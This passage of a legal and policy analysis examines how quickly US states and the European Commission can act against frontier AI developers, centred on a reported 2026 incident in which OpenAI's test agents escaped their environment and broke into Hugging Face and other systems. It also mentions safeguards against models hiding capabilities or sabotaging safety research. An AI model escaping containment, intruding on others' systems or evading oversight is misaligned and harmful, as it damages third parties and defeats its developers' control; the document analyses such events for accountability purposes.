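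- report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days.

It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework.

SB 53's definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore lose control of its agents many times without having to report it under the law.

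The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply to missing documents, prohibited statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for them. The section doesn't mention an injunction. Whistleblowers can seek one, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), but that remedy enforces their own protections and would not stop a model.

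Dunnock makes an extra $100 million a month by skipping its tests, so it would earn back the maximum penalty of $1 million in about seven hours. It would take about 1,470 of these penalties to reach Dunnock's break-even fine. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might count one per release or one per day.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

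The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let the attorney general ask for an injunction and seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought the Act much closer to SB 53, so they may also have removed the express power to seek an injunction. Even if they did, an older New York statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly or persistently breaking the law.

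### A standard that the developer writes

A developer that follows its own framework is self-certifying, because no official reviews the evidence before it releases the model. Corrie, the fictional car-seat maker, certified its seats against a standard that NHTSA wrote, but under SB 53 the developer also writes the standard. It can change the standard later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a developer can break the law by falling short of its framework, it has a reason to promise little and keep the framework vague. California also has no equivalent of NHTSA's spot tests.

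This is partly deliberate. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legislature's statement that it wants more transparency and that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did, and a small non-profit made such a comparison five weeks after the law took effect.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: an allegation within a week

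OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI classed as "high" capability in cybersecurity under its published safety policy. Within a week, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the policy required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing it without them. The safeguards are meant to stop the model from misbehaving on its own, for example by hiding what it can do or sabotaging safety research.

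OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It argued that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high cybersecurity capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It said it would clarify the wording.

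The Midas Project did not think the wording was ambiguous. It also doubted OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy, because OpenAI had no definitive test for it and because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led rankings of how long AI models can work on a task alone.

As in the Cybercab dispute, the company admits what it released and argues about what a text requires. Unlike Tesla, which is interpreting the government's words, OpenAI is interpreting its own. If a court let developers resolve every ambiguity in their own favour, the duty to follow a framework would mean very little. But OpenAI may well have intended this reading all along, and because SB 53's penalties depend on severity, a court might fine it far less than $1 million for an unclear sentence.

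In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the next model in its main line, on 5 March, 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex. Ten months after its statement to Fortune, the office had announced no action over the GPT-5.3-Codex release. Detection took only a few days, compared with nine months for Corrie's seat, but quick detection doesn't help much if no visible action follows.

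### Hugging Face: what happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets.

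Benzinga's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (2026) dates Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July and identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

The table sets what the states did beside what OpenAI did:

| Date in 2026 | Days since OpenAI's disclosure | States | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | 0 | | Discloses that its agents did it |
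| Early August | About 14 | 15 attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | |
| 18 August | 28 | | Announces a two-week pause of some training |
| 24 August | 34 | Alabama announces a subpoena | |
| 26 August | 36 | | Publishes a report and lists new safeguards |
| September | 42 to 71 | California announces a formal investigation | |
| 20 September | 61 | | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
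| 30 September | 71 | California serves a subpoena | Says it has notified 100 outside organisations |
| 1 October | 72 | | Ends the second pause |
| 16 November | 118 | California sues | |

The date of the subpoena comes from *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, writes that the 100 notices went to organisations whose security OpenAI's models had bypassed or whose websites or services the models had harmed. OpenAI's agents had also got into government websites in Australia and the US.

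### What OpenAI changed without an order

Axios reported the August pause, which covered some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks). OpenAI described the second pause in its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. That pause began after a research model gained limited internet access, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

In its August report, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. By November, it was running its frontier training with no live internet access and had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

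Unlike most sales bans, these pauses covered models that OpenAI had not yet released. They cost OpenAI less than a sales ban would, because it kept earning money from its current models. The GPT-6 generation came out while the investigations were open, and it included GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work.

No regulator had ordered either pause. A group of states had demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could run them safely, according to MLex (2026), but such a demand isn't legally binding. It is hard to know how much the states influenced OpenAI, which also had its reputation, customers and staff to consider. The second pause followed a new internal failure, so OpenAI might have paused even without an investigation. Whatever prompted the pauses, OpenAI decided when each one ended, and it could drop its new safeguards unless a court or a settlement bound it to keep them.

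### The two claims in the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. *Consumer Protection* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists two claims.

The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent, the state has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed protections from the models it was testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when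 Hugging Face told it.

The second claim is *public nuisance*, a very old legal idea covering harm to a right shared by a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anybody who relies on a computer connected to the internet. Nuisance claims could suit AI risks because they can address a danger before it has hurt most of the people exposed to it.

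US courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends to companies that sell dangerous products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state's public nuisance law did not cover the sale of opioids. California's courts have been more receptive to such claims. The state also doesn't have to blame OpenAI for what its customers did, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during the company's own tests. But a nuisance claim aims to remove a continuing danger, so evidence that OpenAI's new safeguards work would leave a court less to remedy.

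### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Some evidence suggests that the problem is common. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies mainly rely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Anthropic's agents also broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

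This argument could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals. It could also hurt OpenAI, because the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a problem every lab knows about is easier to foresee. A company can be liable under either claim even if its competitors do the same thing.

### What the state wants

The state is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua.

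The penalties could be tiny or enormous, depending on what counts as a violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each and both defendants were liable, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But if a court counts each person who received a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. At $5,000 per violation, about 294,000 violations would reach Dunnock's break-even fine of $1.47 billion. ChatGPT has far more users than that in California, but the state would have to persuade the court that OpenAI's statements about its testing reached those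 users and that each user counts as a separate violation.

The claim for profits is harder to assess. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it earned nothing from them directly. The state would have to show that OpenAI made money by developing models faster than it safely could. That gain is close to g, the extra profit from noncompliance in the formula for Dunnock, and companies don't list it in their accounts.

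### Did OpenAI answer fully?

The complaint accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to.

Much of the dispute is about the number of incidents OpenAI disclosed. It told investigators about more than 80 but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap doesn't by itself show that OpenAI broke the law, because some of the other incidents may have been minor or may have stayed inside OpenAI's own systems. Even when SB 53 requires a report, the report goes to the state rather than the public, and the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* exempts those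 reports from the state's public records law. The gap matters more to the claim that OpenAI misled the public. Disclosing 27 incidents would give a false picture if OpenAI presented them as the full list, but not if it called them examples.

The dispute also shows why the information stage can take so long. Only OpenAI has the full logs, so the state can't easily tell a complete answer from a partial one. The state served its subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later because it considered the answers inadequate. A lawsuit may get around this problem, since both sides have to hand over relevant documents and a judge can punish a company that refuses.

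Employees are another source of information. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with the outside organisations reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people within the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator has less protection than one who goes to the state.

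### No early order, and little sign of SB 53

News coverage of the lawsuit doesn't mention any request for a preliminary injunction. The complaint includes a request for an injunction, but the court would normally rule on that at the end of the case.

If the state did ask for an early order, it would benefit from California's presumption of public harm, but only after showing that it will probably win. That would be difficult while it complains that it doesn't have the facts. OpenAI would also point to its new safeguards and ask what remains to be stopped. The state's delay also weakens its position. xAI lost its request for an injunction in Minnesota largely because it waited almost three months, and California waited almost four before it sued.

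The heading of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and the news reports don't mention SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a practice that breaks another law is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. If a court treated that failure as a breach of SB 53, the attorney general could get an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, even though SB 53 itself provides only for fines.

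The state may have preferred the older laws because they fit the facts better. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so the attack may not count as a critical safety incident. The older laws also offer more remedies and do not cap total penalties.

### Other states

Other states acted before California. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They thought the company might have violated consumer protection and other laws. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced its subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). By the end of September, there were also reports that the FTC was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

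Other lawsuits concern ChatGPT itself. At least eight states had sued OpenAI by November, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia or suicide. Florida sued in June (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Its Attorney General's Office also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and wants an injunction and to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

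Because several states are acting, OpenAI can't end the matter by settling with one of them. It also has to answer overlapping demands for documents, which may slow each investigation. A comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in November.

### How long the case could take

California filed its lawsuit 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, about a fifth of the average time for NHTSA's preliminary evaluations in the auditors' main sample. The state could move quickly partly because the two companies had made the attack public. If the agents had broken into the systems of a company that didn't notice, the investigation might not have started for a long time.

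A complaint is only an allegation, however, so the enforcement latency has not ended. California law generally allows up to five years to bring a civil case to trial, which would put the deadline in November 2031. Public nuisance cases can take even longer. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The OpenAI case could end much sooner if the two sides settle.

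If OpenAI keeps up its 2026 pace of about one flagship model every 44 days, it will release about 16 more during a two-year case. An order to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol would be pointless by then. But the state is challenging how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, so an order could cover whichever models OpenAI is testing when the case ends. It would not affect tests that OpenAI had already run.

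## Frontier AI in the European Union: the Commission's powers

California sued OpenAI under laws much older than SB 53, which allows only fairly small fines. The European Commission has stronger powers over the same companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to test a developer's model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a model off the market before opening a case.

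### Duties but no approval

A developer can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without approval. It must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The most capable models may also pose *systemic risks*, or risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The AI Act presumes that a model poses these risks if it took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks.

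They must also tell the Commission once they know they are developing such a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). No waiting period follows this notice. Most of these developers have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties.

### A year of duties without fines

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the article on fines as an exception to the 2025 start date.

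The law therefore set a minimum enforcement latency, which was a year for a model released on the first day. The Commission would still have had to investigate after that. All five of the main GPT-5 models in the earlier table came out during that year, as did five of the six Claude Opus models. Dunnock, the fictional AI developer, could have released its untested model in August 2025, earned its extra $600 million and retired the model six months before the Commission could demand any documents. A later fine would be doubtful, because EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the breach. This protection would not cover a breach that continued past 2 August 2026.

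Models on sale before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and its successor five months later. A model like that could be retired before the duties applied to it.

The year gave developers time to adapt and the Commission time to write its procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission adopted the procedural rules on 20 July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision in the meantime as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That probably helped developers that wanted to comply, but it would have done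 little about one like Dunnock.

### From the first question to a recall

The Commission usually starts by asking for information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The developer must answer by the date the Commission sets, and remains responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and any access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logs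 that would record the Commission's tests. A developer that cannot see the tests will find it harder to hide evidence, as the breast implant maker PIP did when TÜV Rheinland warned it before every visit. The developer could still hand over the wrong version of the model.

*Article 93* then lets the Commission request measures from the developer, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A request is weaker than a ban, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before requesting measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, it can request a recall without doing so, as long as it considers the recall necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

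The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any of these steps. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding and end the matter.

### Fines and time limits

Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The developer can see the Commission's file only once it has received the findings.

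| Step | Time limit for the developer | Time limit for the Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Set by the Commission | None |
| Access for an evaluation | Set by the Commission | None |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 21 days | None |
| Decision to fine | | Five years after the breach ends, which can restart |

The last limit is five years, but any information request, access request, opening of proceedings or even invitation to a dialogue restarts it, up to a total of ten years. Time a case spends in court does not count. Dunnock could replace its model 20 times in ten years and still be fined for the first one, but a limit this distant gives the Commission no reason to hurry.

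Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3% fine reaches Dunnock's break-even figure of $1.47 billion only if Dunnock's annual turnover is at least $49 billion. A company with a turnover of $65 billion would face a fine of at most $1.95 billion. If a breach were worth 10% of that company's revenue for six months, the break-even fine would be four times as much.

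Delay can also raise the maximum fine. In EU competition law, the "preceding" year whose revenue sets the maximum is the one before the decision, not the one before the breach. If courts read the AI Act in the same way, the maximum for a developer whose revenue doubles every year would double with each year the case lasts, which would far outweigh a discount rate of 10%. However, the Commission does not have to impose the maximum.

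### An order before the case opens

The Commission's fastest tool is in Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission may order interim measures against the developer of a general-purpose AI model before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must find prima facie (at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act. The measures can include preventing the model from being made available on the market.

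The Article 5(3) test is easier to meet than the usual tests for interim orders. A US federal judge applying the Winter test must find that irreparable harm is likely, and EU competition law requires a risk of harm that is both serious and irreparable. Article 5(3) requires a risk of serious damage and doesn't mention irreparability. A 2% chance of a deadly attack would probably fail the Winter test but might well meet this one. The Commission also doesn't need a judge's permission.

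The Commission still has to point to a breach, so it cannot use Article 5(3) against a dangerous model whose developer has met every duty. That gap may be small, because failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself a breach.

The main issue in Dunnock's case would be urgency. The company's own documents would show that it skipped the tests, so a first-sight finding should be easy. But the missing tests would show only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The Commission could reply that not knowing is itself the risk, and this argument would be much stronger if Dunnock's previous model had come close to a dangerous capability.

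If the Commission stopped the model after one month, the break-even fine would fall to about $244 million. A fine of 3% of turnover could reach that at a turnover of about $8 billion instead of $49 billion. An order before release would be stronger still, since Dunnock would earn nothing from the breach. It would in effect replace self-certification with pre-market approval for that one model.

### What Article 5(3) leaves open

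Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the consultation draft already contained the clause in nearly the same words.

The regulation sets no limit on how long an order can last and does not provide for review. The Commission's order against Meta over WhatsApp, by contrast, ends in June 2029 at the latest.

The right to be heard is also unclear. The 21 days apply to preliminary findings, which come much later. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* refers to separate procedural guarantees in Article 94, which applies the hearing rules from EU product law. Those rules let an authority act before the hearing in an urgent case, so a developer might be heard only after its model had gone offline.

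Article 5(3) allows interim measures "before opening proceedings" and contains nothing about orders after that. On a literal reading, the Commission loses this power when it opens a case, and would then have to rely on requests under Article 93. But the phrase may mean only that the Commission doesn't have to wait for a formal case. It is also unclear whether an earlier order would remain in force once a case is open. Until a court settles this, the Commission has a reason to delay opening a case if it thinks it may need an interim order.

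A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to issue interim orders. In competition law that power is in the main law, but here it is in a regulation that the Commission adopted to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. EU law lets the Commission fill in details this way, but not add essential new powers. The Commission could answer that the Act already lets it request a withdrawal, and that an interim order is only a quicker version of that. This answer seems weaker for an order against a model that is not yet on sale.

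### Review by the EU courts

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul an interim order, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer normally has to show that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm in the meantime. EU judges usually treat lost revenue as repairable unless it threatens the company's survival, so a large developer would struggle to get a suspension, more than a start-up with one model would.

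Delay then harms the developer. If Dunnock won its appeal after four months, about as long as Meta had already waited for a ruling on WhatsApp, it would have at most two months left to sell its model. The EU courts have wider powers over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

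On 1 September, the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies with questions. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said these were mostly about safety and copyright (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

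OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Commission's AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins. The office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report of 14 October relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The panel held a special meeting that day on incidents in which developers had lost control of models (the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*).

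Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not formally opened one by early December, nor had it announced an interim order against either company. In its requests, the Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc.

California had already sued OpenAI by then, but the Commission had held its powers for only about four months and was using them for the first time.

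### Does the Act cover a model that is not on sale?

Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the break-ins, because they happened during tests. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market (Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). On this view, a developer has no duties under the Act for a model it has not yet released.

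People familiar with the Commission's inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, since developers have to notify the Commission while still developing a model, and Article 55 requires them to assess risks from developing it as well as from selling it. The lawyers can reply that these duties apply to general-purpose AI models, and that a model still in testing does not yet meet the definition. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not explicitly provide for that.

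The Commission may be able to avoid the dispute. The models that attacked Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale during the tests, the exclusion would be hard to apply to it. The Commission could also wait until a developer releases a model and then ask what the developer did about the risks it had seen in testing.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission could keep a model off the market after an incident but could not make the tests safer, and a faster procedure would not close this gap in EU law.

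### Who does the work

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. If the whole unit worked on the August requests, there would be little more than one person for each company.

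Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is not directly comparable with the 40 in the safety unit, since people outside the unit also supervise these models. More staff would help most with evaluations, which need rare skills. But hiring more people did not obviously help NHTSA, the US vehicle regulator, open more cases.

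The Office can get some outside help. It has launched a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, though it must check their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

### Separate powers over chatbots and other AI systems

The rules above cover models. A chatbot is an AI *system* built on a model, and in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over some systems. According to the amended Act on EUR-Lex, these powers cover systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

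A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to look into it. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is two-thirds of the product life of Dunnock's model.

Under the new Articles 75a to 75d, the Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep data. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their development in the US, where the Office cannot inspect premises under these powers, so it would depend more on remote inspections and written answers. A company may decline a simple request for information, but it must answer if the Office requires the information by decision.

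The Office also has the ordinary powers of a product safety authority over these systems, including the power to act immediately against a serious risk. It keeps these powers after a case opens. If the Commission had already opened proceedings over a model and could no longer use Article 5(3), it might still be able to restrict the chatbot. That would not stop the developer from selling access to the model to other businesses, which build their own systems on it.

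A case about a system otherwise runs much like a case about a model. The Office sends preliminary findings, and it can accept binding commitments or order the company to comply within a reasonable period. It must publish its final decisions and name the company. The Omnibus leaves some of the procedure to a further implementing act, including the details of access to the file and the events that interrupt the five-year limit on the Office's powers.

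The main difference is the daily penalty, which can reach 5% of average daily turnover for a company that disobeys a decision about a system. At a turnover of $65 billion a year, that is about $8.9 million a day, more than the $3.3 million a day that Dunnock's breach brings in. Regulation 2026/1755 mentions periodic penalties for models in its rules on time limits, but none of its articles provides for them.

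The Office can impose a daily penalty on a company that disobeys a final decision, but that would come too late for a model that is on sale for six months. It can also impose one while the model is still on sale, if the company fails to answer an information request made by decision. California had no such penalty when it thought OpenAI's answers were incomplete, so it went to court.

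## Ways to reduce the effect of delay for frontier AI

If the European Commission makes a preliminary finding that a developer has broken the AI Act, it can order the developer's model off the market as an interim measure. US federal law has no equivalent power specific to AI models, though a bill before Congress would create one. Lawmakers could also leave cases slow and change what a developer gains or pays in the meantime. For Dunnock, the fictional developer that skips its safety tests, a law could shorten the time the model earns money, reduce what it earns in that time, or increase what Dunnock expects to pay.

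| Option | What it changes for Dunnock | Who pays for the regulator's mistakes | What the regulator needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | No gain unless reviewers miss the breach | Developers and users, who wait | Expert reviewers for every release |
| Notice and a waiting period | No gain if the regulator objects in time | Developers and users, for a shorter time | Staff who can judge a model in weeks |
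| Independent audit before release | A higher chance of discovery | The developer, which pays for the audit | Staff to license and check auditors |
| Staged release with conditions | A smaller gain in the first weeks | Users who wait for wider access | Data on early use |
| Agency stop order | Sales end within days | The developer and its users, until review | A small expert team, always available |
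| Court order | Sales end within days or weeks | The public if a judge wrongly refuses | Lawyers, and evidence that persuades a judge |
| Daily penalties and repayment of profits | A penalty that grows with the breach | A developer that honestly misread the rule | A way to count breaches and measure profits |
| Bond or insurance | Money set aside before the breach | Small developers that cannot raise it | Somebody to set the amount |

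Two federal proposals from 2026 use several of these options. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Anthropic wrote the other proposal and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October.

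### Approval or a short wait

Approval stops Dunnock, but it also delays every honest developer. In the earlier comparison, a three-month review was worth its cost only if noncompliant models did more than $1.35 billion of harm a month.

A waiting period like the one for US mergers would cost less. Suppose developers must notify a regulator 30 days before each release. Nine releases in ten comply, and each of those loses a month of benefits worth $300 million, so the average cost is $270 million per release. If the regulator catches half of the noncompliant models during the wait, and each would otherwise have been on sale for six months, the wait prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.3 months of harm per release. It is then worthwhile if a noncompliant model does more than $900 million of harm a month. If the regulator catches only a third, the threshold is back at $1.35 billion.

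The workload would also be smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI together released a flagship model every 19 days for much of 2026. At that rate, a regulator would have one or two of their filings open at any time with a 30-day wait, and about five with a three-month review. But the regulator would still need the power to block a release when the wait ends, and in merger cases, blocking a deal means going to court.

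### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as the power to make a company test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the company may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet.

The regulator has to know what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer or one of its customers can change a model by training it further or by connecting it to software that lets it act. This makes it hard to decide which changes need a new approval, or whether test results for one version apply to the next. Lawmakers can partly address this by defining which changes count. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give officials 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial modification". Under a rule like that, developers would still classify most of their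 own updates.

The regulator also has to know what might go wrong. Drug reviewers look for liver damage because doctors have studied it for decades and can estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a full list of the harms an AI model could cause, let alone their probabilities. Testers who try to make a model misbehave can only look for problems they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

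This is their strongest objection, but it also applies to the alternatives, since a judge or an insurer would have to estimate the same unknown risks. A regulator could avoid some of the problem by checking things that don't require a probability, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet, which would have been useful to ask OpenAI before July 2026.

Finally, the regulator has to see what companies are doing. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to do the studies they promise after approval. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 such studies. AI development is also easier to hide than drug development. It is more dangerous too, because somebody could steal an unreleased model, while an abandoned drug sits on a shelf. Carpenter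 and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval before a large training run as well as before release.

Approval regulation may still be possible for AI. The largest training runs need huge data centres, whose operators could tell a regulator about them. If the cost of training leaves only a few developers, a regulator could know them all, but cheaper methods could let small companies build dangerous models too. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggested that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. A government could then try approval on a few developers, learn from the results and drop it if it failed.

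### Outside auditors

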